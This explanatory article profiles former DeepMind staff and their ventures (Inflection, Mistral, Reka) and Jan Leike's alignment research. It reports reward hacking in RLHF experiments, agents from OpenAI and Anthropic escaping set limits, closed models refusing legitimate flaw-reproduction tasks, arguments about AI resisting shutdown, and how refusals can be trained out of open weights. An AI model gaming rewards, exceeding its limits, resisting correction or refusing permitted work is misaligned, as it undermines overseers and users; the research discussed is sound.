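# Former DeepMind staff: Inflection, Mistral, Reka and safety researchers who moved elsewhere

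## DeepMind and the people who left it

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build general AI, a system that could take on almost any intellectual task. In a staff note published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis recalled that many people at the time thought this was science fiction. The lab's first programs learned to play Atari games. It became famous for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google bought the company in January 2014 for an undisclosed price. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of between $400 million and $500 million.

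For the next nine years DeepMind ran largely on its own, with Google's money and computers and the freedom to do research that wasn't aimed at a product, according to Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*. That changed in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. The combined lab makes Gemini, the family of models used in Google's products. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily management, according to the memos in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

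Gemini is a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then adapt it to answer questions and do tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a separate problem from making the system capable, because a model that predicts text well has learned to continue all kinds of text, including kinds nobody wants from it. Some developers release a model with open weights, which means they publish its parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model.

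### The authors of Gopher

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021. The researchers trained six models of increasing size on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison. Size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less with logic and mathematics. The later careers of a few of the paper's 80 authors roughly indicate where DeepMind's language-model expertise went.

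Karén Simonyan advised the Gopher project and worked on distillation, which means training a small model to copy a large one. He later co-founded Inflection AI, a chatbot company, with Suleyman. Arthur Mensch, who tested how well Gopher answered factual questions from memory, co-founded Mistral AI in Paris to build open models. Both companies appear in *DeepMind's Offspring Proliferate*, a 2023 round-up of start-ups by former staff. Cyprien de Masson d'Autume helped to build Gopher's training data and then co-founded Reka AI, as Smith reported. Geoffrey Irving helped to design the model and its training. He later became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and in 2026 he co-founded a nonprofit called Resolution.

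Igor Babuschkin and Toby Pohlen, who had worked on Gopher's software and on the system that served the model to users, became founding members of xAI, the company Elon Musk started in 2023. Babuschkin left in August 2025 to set up an investment firm for AI safety research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Co-founder Babuschkin Departs To Launch AI Safety Investment Firm*. Business Today (2026) reported that Pohlen left in February 2026, and by mid-March nine of the eleven founders other than Musk had gone, according to Fortune (2026). Sid Jayakumar founded Finster AI. Oriol Vinyals became a technical co-lead of Gemini, then left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with three senior Google colleagues, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup*. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, is also a Gopher author. This list includes only people with notable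 later careers, so it can't be used to estimate how many Gopher authors left.

Jan Leike, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, had already left for OpenAI and is not among the 80, but the paper still draws on his ideas. Rae and colleagues gave the development of safe AI as a central motivation for building language models. They argued that people's wishes are often subtle, and that people need language to explain them to a machine and to follow the machine's account of what it did. They pointed to proposals for breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to supervise. These included Irving's debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and Leike's recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of other AI systems.

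The same authors thought that developers could deal with many of a model's harms after its initial training, through further training, monitoring and staged release. They added that this was an empirical claim, and that if it was wrong, the mistakes would remain until someone trained a new model. Open weights make the claim harder to sustain, because a developer who has published a model's parameters can't monitor how strangers use their copies or recall those copies.

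### How many people left

The published counts measure different things. *DeepMind's Offspring Proliferate* cites a 2023 Business Insider count of nearly 200 former DeepMind employees who had founded or joined start-ups, but does not explain how they were counted. Analytics India Magazine reported the same research as more than 200 people who had *built* start-ups, which is a much stronger claim because joining a start-up is not the same as building one. Smith used LinkedIn profiles to count only founders and found 16 in the year to November 2023, up from seven in the year before.

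In the spring of 2026, Evertrace, a data firm that serves investors, counted 112 DeepMind alumni who had launched a start-up or seemed to be preparing one. It searched public sources such as company registrations, patents and research grants. Tech.eu's *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months* reports that only 38 of them had started a company. The other 74 had moved into a "stealth" role, which usually means working on an unannounced start-up, though Tech.eu had not established that each of them was doing so. Evertrace also defined alumni broadly, including three former interns, a consultant and someone who had received a DeepMind scholarship.

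Reports also disagree about the period. Tech.eu gives 18 months, while Chandler (2026), in *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*, gives both the past 12 months and the time since the second quarter of 2025. Chandler's figure of 37 alumni start-ups in the UK and Europe is the total number of people on Evertrace's list in those countries, including those in stealth roles. The number of actual European companies is very probably much lower.

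Zeki Data, a British firm, looked at employment instead. Its analysts used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, and left out managers, executives and interns. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, published the results:

| Measure | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
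| People hired for each one who left | 12 (second quarter of 2023), 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 5.7 (2025) | 22 (2025) |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | 27% | 97% | 152% |
| Share of DeepMind's leavers who went there, past 12 months | n/a | 14% | 25% |

Meta hired another 21% of those who left. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Google DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

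By these numbers, DeepMind is still growing. It hires about two people for each one who leaves, and its share of hiring could fall simply because rivals that started small are hiring faster. The drop from 12 to 2 may also be misleading. The merger took place in the second quarter of 2023, and if Zeki counted Google Brain's staff as new arrivals, that alone might account for much of the starting figure. The third quarter of 2026 was not yet over when Zeki compiled its data. Zeki may also undercount staff because it relies on public information.

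The merger also makes all the later counts harder to interpret. Someone who spent a decade at Google Brain in California and resigned in 2025 is officially a former Google DeepMind employee, though they may never have worked with anyone from the London lab. For example, two of Vinyals's co-founders, Jeff Dean and Quoc Le, came from the Google side. None of the published breakdowns separates safety researchers from other staff, so we can't use the counts to determine whether people who worried about AI risk left at a higher rate than people who didn't.

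### Why they left

People gave opposing reasons for leaving in 2023. Some thought the lab was becoming too commercial. Jayakumar told Smith that DeepMind had hired senior researchers to recreate an academic setting inside a company, and that their morale fell once products came first. He described their view as "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority". A former research scientist, whom Smith did not name, left because he doubted that basic research like his would survive the demand for commercial results.

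Others found DeepMind too slow. Mensch said he had left because it was "not innovative enough". Another founder complained that a large listed company worries too much about releasing something imperfect, and that a small one can learn from its users sooner. Jayakumar approved of the turn to products and said he would have worried more if the lab had stuck to open-ended research. So some people probably wanted the merger sooner, while others didn't want it at all. An investor also told Smith that recruiters were calling DeepMind's researchers with talk of salaries of $700,000 or $800,000. Google DeepMind declined an interview, but its head of communications, Dex Hunter-Torricke, said that its work reached billions of people and that it was still attracting the best talent.

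By 2026 the complaints had more to do with Google trailing OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) were frustrated by this and described a rush to get shares in those companies before they went public. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Researchers also had less freedom to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline in DeepMind's hiring coincided with those rules, but they may not have caused it, since the pay on offer elsewhere was rising over the same period. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing research.

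A Google spokesperson told Nolan that people moved regularly between technology companies, and denied that power was shifting from London to California. Dean's exit became public on the same day as Hassabis's change of role, so outsiders linked the two, but a spokesperson said they were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Alex Turner was one of the few people in these accounts who gave safety or ethics as the reason for leaving. He had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team and resigned in June 2026 over Google's April contract with the Pentagon, which allowed the US military to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reported that Turner wrote that months of argument inside the company had achieved nothing. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against the deal, citing autonomous weapons and mass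 surveillance. They objected to what people might do with an obedient model, which is a different worry from alignment.

It is hard to know how far to trust these explanations. The 2026 accounts come from only a handful of people, most of them anonymous. Founders who need to raise money have a reason to describe their old employer as slow. Colleagues and investors cite pay as a motive for other people, but nobody in these articles gives it as their own.

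### Recent founders

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and led research on reinforcement learning at DeepMind, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and repeats what earns it a reward. Silver wants to use the method to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), investors put in $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round so far. Four of the company's six new cofounders came from DeepMind. One of them, Wojciech Czarnecki, was not on Evertrace's list in the spring because he did not yet count as a founder. Thore Graepel, another of AlphaGo's creators, launched Metis Reasoning in October 2026 with three co-founders and a team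 of 12. According to *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026), the founders hold that language models make things up, that nobody can audit their reasoning, and that users can't inspect the knowledge behind an answer. They want a system that records what it knows and how certain it is, and accepts a new claim only when the evidence supports it. Better language models may well make fewer errors, but that would not answer the complaints about auditing. Rishub Jain, also formerly of DeepMind, chose a nonprofit instead, where he works on AI safety.

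## The companies: Inflection, Mistral and Reka

### Inflection AI

Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection AI in March 2022 with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who had not worked at DeepMind. At DeepMind, Suleyman had worked more on applications and policy than on research. He launched DeepMind Health, which built software for British hospitals, and led a project that cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. DeepMind put him on leave in August 2019 after staff accused him of bullying, and its leaders told employees that his management style had fallen short. He then took a policy job at Google, which he left in January 2022. Simonyan was a scientist who, besides Gopher, had worked on WaveNet, which generates speech, and AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

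Inflection released a chatbot called Pi, short for "personal intelligence", in May 2023. Its designers wanted it to hold a friendly conversation, remember what a user had told it and offer emotional support. Suleyman hoped it would eventually become a digital chief of staff. In June 2023 the company, which had already raised $225 million, raised another $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others at a valuation of $4 billion.

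A month later Inflection and six other companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, with help from outsiders, and to protect unreleased weights from theft.

Inflection's original team broke up eight months after that. On 19 March 2024 Suleyman and Simonyan left to run a new division called Microsoft AI, and Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's 70 or so employees. Microsoft also paid Inflection a reported $650 million to license its technology, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors. The fee was less than half of what they had invested, so any full repayment must have also drawn on other money, such as unspent cash. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, which gave him ties to both companies.

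Microsoft had acquired the people and the right to use the technology without buying the company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated whether this counted as a merger. In September 2024 it decided that the deal had created a "merger situation", because the staff, their know-how and the licence together amounted to a business changing hands. It then cleared the deal because Pi had too few British users for its loss as a competitor to matter. The first finding is probably more important for other start-ups, because it means that a company can't avoid a British merger review just by hiring a rival's staff instead of buying the rival.

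Inflection still exists. Sean White took over as chief executive, and the company turned to selling AI to businesses. In May 2024 it signed another set of commitments at a summit in Seoul, but by then the people who had trained its models worked for Microsoft. Microsoft had also signed both sets, so they still worked for a company that had made the same promises. Inflection's own safety record, however, effectively stopped there.

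### Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, in charge of the Copilot chatbot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI kept it from pursuing human-level general AI by itself. They renegotiated the contract in October 2025, and a few weeks later Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. In March 2026 Microsoft gave Copilot to another executive, Jacob Andreou. Suleyman lost the consumer products but still leads the superintelligence team, which builds Microsoft's own models and released seven in June 2026.

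Suleyman expects a lot from AI but strongly wants to limit it. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, describes AI as a source of "radical abundance" that could also help people make pathogens or begin to improve its own design dangerously fast. He proposes containment, meaning technical, legal and international measures to keep a technology under human control. At Microsoft, he aims to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence," systems that work on problems such as medicine and clean energy, with firm limits on how independently they can act. It's unclear how long those limits could hold, since a system that makes original discoveries needs considerable freedom to decide what to try next.

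By late 2026, Mustafa Suleyman expected AI models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*). He also insists that they are not conscious. In September he warned that AI could become a "silicon species" that rivals humans (Euronews, 2026, *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns*). The same week he criticised Anthropic, saying that the way it trains its Claude models could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*).

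Suleyman had argued in a 2025 essay that people will start campaigning for a system's rights if it merely seems conscious. If they succeed, switching the system off or retraining it may come to look like injuring it, and developers would find both harder to do. This argument holds even if nobody knows whether a model has experiences, and Anthropic's stated position is roughly that nobody does. His flat denial of AI consciousness is harder to defend, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. Even a model with no inner life could resist control if its training had given it goals that it couldn't achieve if shut down.

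### Mensch and the Chinchilla result

Arthur Mensch joined DeepMind in his late twenties and quit at 30 to start Mistral AI, which was founded in April 2023. His co-founders were Timothée Lacroix, a friend from college, and Guillaume Lample. Both came from Meta rather than DeepMind, and had worked on Meta's LLaMA language models. *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) describes the founding.

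Mensch's best-known work at DeepMind concerns how to use a fixed amount of computing power. A developer can train a larger model or train a smaller one on more text. Researchers at OpenAI had advised in 2020 that most of any increase in computing power should go into model size, and Gopher followed that pattern. To test this advice, Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). In one set of experiments, they fixed the amount of computing power and varied the model's size to find which size gave the lowest prediction error. Very small models couldn't learn enough from the text, and very large ones used up the computing power before they had trained on much of it. The best size lay in between. As computing power increased, the best size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate. With ten times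 the computing power, a developer should use roughly three times the parameters and three times the text.

The cost of training is approximately

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model that is already trained needs only the first two. The researchers tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla on about the same budget as Gopher:

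| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Training operations (6*ND*) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token in use (2*N*) | 560 billion | 140 billion |
| Score on MMLU, a broad exam | 60% | 67.5% |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took about a quarter as much compute to run, and it beat Gopher on most tasks. Simonyan also co-wrote the paper, so both Inflection and Mistral started with someone who knew the result first-hand.

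The rule minimises the cost of *training*, but a company also pays each time someone uses the model. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a 35-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla if it trained on 4 trillion tokens. Training would take 8.4 × 10²³ operations, about 2.5 × 10²³ more than Chinchilla needed, but processing each token in use would take 70 billion fewer operations. After about 3.6 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have needed less computation overall, and a popular product can process that many tokens quickly. A small model also fits on cheaper hardware, which matters a great deal if customers run it themselves.

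Mistral built its first product on this reasoning. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang and colleagues, 2023) described a model with about 7 billion parameters that beat a Meta model nearly twice its size on every benchmark in the comparison. The paper argued that the field had focused on the trade-off between ability and training cost, and should also consider the cost of running a model.

### Mistral in late 2026

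Mistral's current flagship is Mistral Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk" after internet slang for a fat cat. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. The model contains 128 groups of parameters called experts and sends each token through four of them, plus one that all tokens share. By the rule above, a token takes about 98 billion operations, fewer than with Chinchilla. This design reduces computation but not memory, because a user's machines still have to hold all trillion parameters. Mistral trained the model in its own European data centres over roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*.

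Mistral's Large 4 is a strong open model that trails the best. In October, an independent index ranked the preview first among models from outside the US and China, but behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The finished version came tenth of 23 on a later edition of the index (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). It does best at coding, where it roughly ties with the leading open model and uses 47% fewer tokens per task. Mensch told French radio that Mistral was only a few months from catching the American companies (Journal du Net, 2026, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*).

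Funding is less of an obstacle for Mistral than it was. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, calls this the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company.

### The dispute over open weights

Mensch's main argument for open weights is that anyone who uses a closed model depends on the company that hosts it and on that company's government. He told the French parliament in May 2026 that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or become a "vassal state". The following month the US Commerce Department temporarily cut off foreign access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model that European companies and governments wanted for cyber defence. Nobody can cut off a model already running on a customer's own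 machines. The independence is only partial, however, because Mistral still relies on American chips and cloud services, as Nolan notes.

He also makes a commercial case, arguing in July that closed providers keep their customers' data and may go on to compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observed that this advice steers businesses towards Mistral. But the first Mistral Large, which the company launched in February 2024 alongside a partnership with Microsoft, was itself a closed model. Large 4's weights are free to download, modify and use, but a company needs a separate licence to offer the model as a service.

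The safety objection dates from September 2023, when Mistral put the chat version of Mistral 7B online with a note that it had no moderation. 404 Media reported that the model gave detailed instructions for murder and ethnic cleansing, and that nobody could withdraw it because copies were already circulating. Mensch argued at the time that such models gave people little information they couldn't find with a search engine. That was a reasonable defence of a small model in 2023, but it is much less convincing for a model that Mistral promotes for its skill at finding and reproducing security flaws.

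On cybersecurity, Mistral has a better reply, which is that defenders need these skills too and closed models often refuse to help them. In one test, a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because, as Maier explains, they refused the task. The closed models therefore do refuse legitimate work, but these scores are little help in judging which model is more skilled, and reproducing a flaw is also the first step in attacking it. On a broader index of defensive skills, Large 4 scored 51%, behind open models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, according to the chart Mistral published with the weights.

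Mistral took more care with this release than with its first. It planned about three weeks of testing by developers, security specialists and government authorities before it published the weights at the end of October. It kept training during those weeks, and the model's score on one coding benchmark rose from 28% to 41%, so the early testers tested a weaker model than the public received. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on three standard test sets, the highest rate it measured among open models.

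Maier objects that anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and none of these figures measures how easy that is. Mistral supplies a version with reduced moderation only to vetted partners, but a capable attacker can probably make something similar from the public one. The company has also seen some cyber misuse on its own service and is adjusting its safeguards in response, though that won't change the copies people have already downloaded.

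If several Chinese open models are about as good at attacking software, Large 4 adds little to what criminals can already do. That argument would no longer hold if Mistral achieved its aim of leading the field.

### Extinction risk and the EU AI Act

Mensch has never put much weight on the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. In 2024 he told the New York Times that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in AGI. He was still playing down apocalyptic risks in October 2026.

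He does accept that AI agents can be dangerous in a more ordinary way. He told CNBC in September that an agent with many tools may do things nobody expected, so companies need systems to contain it. Mistral gives its business customers software to monitor their agents, and it has no plans to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, quotes him as saying that the American safety debate has been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He could point to an OpenAI agent that had recently got into an Australian government website, and to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had reached real organisations' systems during tests.

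The same incidents can support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic employ far more safety researchers than Mistral does, and their agents still escaped the limits set for them. Perhaps the companies were careless, as Mensch thinks, or perhaps containment is hard, in which case it will get harder for Mistral too as its models improve. Mensch also has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, because Mistral is behind and has just raised money to catch up.

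His views on the EU's AI Act follow from the same belief that danger lies in how people use a model. During the final negotiations in 2023, he argued that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying models. He pointed out that governments ban malware but don't regulate the programming language it was written in. Supporters of rules for models replied that a small firm building on someone else's model can't see how the developer trained it and often can't fix its faults, so the duty should fall on the developer. Some members of the European Parliament were angry when the Microsoft partnership became public, because Mistral had lobbied as an independent European alternative to American companies.

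The final Act does regulate general-purpose models. It exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Large 4 is probably above that threshold. Franzen reports that it was trained on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months, which at 20 to 35% of their rated speed comes to between 1 and 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. In July 2025 Mensch signed an open letter from European executives asking for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act. Mistral also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that month, so he was willing to work within the rules while trying to delay them.

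### Mistral's safety record

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Mistral promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it missed the deadline. The framework was supposed to set out what level of risk the company would consider intolerable, and to commit it not to develop or release a model whose risk it couldn't keep below that level.

Outside assessors have been harsh. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July, and Mistral came last with 0.33 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. Its grades are set here beside those of Mensch's former employer:

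| Area | Google DeepMind | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | C | F |
| Existential safety | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B- | D- |
| Overall | C | F |

The institute campaigns on extinction risk, so it is unlikely to share Mensch's priorities. A company can lose marks for what it hasn't published as well as what it has done badly. The F for current harms is harder to explain in these ways, since Mensch himself says present-day misuse is what matters. xAI and DeepSeek also failed overall. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. The grades came out before Large 4, so they don't reflect its testing period or its refusal rates.

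Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models as a group also did worst in a tracker of how AI agents behave. This is weaker evidence about Mistral, because open models from different developers vary a lot. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused only 51% of harmful cyber requests on Mistral's own refusal tests.

### Reka AI

Reka is the smallest of the three companies by funding, and outsiders know the least about it. Dani Yogatama, its chief executive, and co-founder Cyprien de Masson d'Autume both came from DeepMind, where they had worked on lifelong language learning, the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. Their 2019 method stored past examples for the model to revisit. Among the other co-founders, Yi Tay came from Google Brain and Mikel Artetxe from Meta. Google Brain had merged with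 DeepMind by the time Tay returned to Google in late 2024, so he joined Google DeepMind.

Reka builds multimodal models, which take in images, video and audio as well as text. It released three in 2024, called Core, Flash and Edge. Edge is a good example of the economics described above. Reka trained its 7 billion parameters on 4.5 trillion tokens, which is about 640 tokens per parameter, or 32 times Chinchilla's ratio. In 2025 Reka published the weights of a later version of Flash.

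Snowflake, a data company that had already invested in Reka, held talks in May 2024 about buying it for more than $1 billion, according to press reports. The talks ended without a deal, and Reka stayed independent. In July 2025 Snowflake and Nvidia invested $110 million in Reka at a valuation of over $1 billion, about the price discussed in the talks. Little is documented about Reka's safety work or its position in late 2026, and it did not sign the Seoul commitments.

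## Jan Leike: from DeepMind to OpenAI and Anthropic

Jan Leike has worked on alignment at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and has never founded a company. He wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning at the Australian National University, spent six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and then joined DeepMind, where he worked with Shane Legg. Much of his work since then follows from the idea that people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge alone if other AI systems help them.

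### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a clean table or a helpful answer, and a system trained on a rough substitute may raise the number without doing what people wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with human judgement. The paper was a joint project of DeepMind and OpenAI, where its first author, Paul Christiano, worked.

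In their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Meanwhile, the system trains to get high scores from the reward model.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the total scores of clips A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

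*P*(A preferred to B) = exp(*R*(A)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))]

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model gives A a 73% chance of winning, because exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72). Training adjusts the model a little if the person picks A, and more if they pick B, because the prediction was then further off. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which caps the predicted probability at 95% and keeps a few careless answers from counting for too much.

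A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave results nearly as good as training on the true reward. Atari games were harder, and the method fell well short on some of them. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing needed to train on one game.

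They also found that when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system learned to exploit gaps in the reward model. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helped prevent this, but only because a person watching the clips could see that something was wrong.

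### Recursive reward modelling

A person can't tell from a clip of a new gene spreading through an ecosystem whether releasing it was a good idea. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a way to extend the method to such tasks. They assumed that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Developers would first train an assistant on a task simple enough for people to judge. The assistant would then help people judge a harder task, which would let them train a more capable assistant, and so on.

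Their example was an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to compare them would take too long, so assistants would summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could check the results. They also imagined an AI that runs experiments and writes research papers, with another AI to check whether it had done the experiments properly.

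The scheme has two obvious ways to fail. If the people and assistants forget to check some aspect of the result, the new system can do anything with that aspect. Errors may also build up from one generation of assistants to the next. If each generation had a 95% chance of judging soundly (an invented number) and nothing corrected its mistakes, the chance that ten generations in a row judged soundly would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Leike and colleagues hoped that assistants could learn to look for each other's mistakes, but left this as an open question. They said that they were proposing a line of research, and that carrying it out would not guarantee alignment.

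They also acknowledged the problem of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward through a loophole. In one Atari experiment, the reward model's score kept rising while the real game score collapsed. They called this possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

### OpenAI and the Superalignment team

Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and helped apply RLHF to language models. For InstructGPT (2022), contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the answers the model produced. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language model to score well on it. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike also worked on ChatGPT and on the alignment of GPT-4. RLHF was very useful commercially, but the contractors mostly judged text they could understand, so its success was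 little evidence of how well it would work on the harder tasks he had written about in 2018.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July. Leike discussed the plan on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would build an AI alignment researcher about as good as a human one, make sure it was trustworthy, and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

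The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and Leike then wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*. He said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and had gradually lost trust in them, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%.

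Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he was sad to see Leike go. He agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the company's record and said there was no proven playbook for developing general AI. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

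Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-authored the 2017 paper. Leike went there to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, according to *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* (2024). This work closely matched the Superalignment agenda at OpenAI.

At Anthropic, Leike became a co-lead of the Alignment Science team. His position in late 2026 is less certain, because in September *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) described his colleague Evan Hubinger as leading alignment science there. The two may share the job, or Leike's role may have changed.

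### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Researchers don't yet have a superhuman system, so they need a stand-in to study how people might supervise one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike and Sutskever, suggests one. A weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, some incorrectly. A stronger model then trains on those labels.

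The strong model might simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. It might also do better than its teacher, because it already knows a lot from its original training and may only need the labels to show which task it should do. The researchers measured this with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model's score after training on correct labels. With a teacher score of 60%, a student score of 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

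In 2023, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers encouraged it to keep its confident answers where they differed from the weaker model's labels. It did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which was discouraging because reward models are trained to make exactly this prediction.

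The comparison with human supervisors is imperfect. A future model may have so much information about people that it easily predicts their mistakes and learns to repeat them. Measuring PGR also requires correct answers, which people wouldn't have for work they couldn't judge.

### Nine automated researchers

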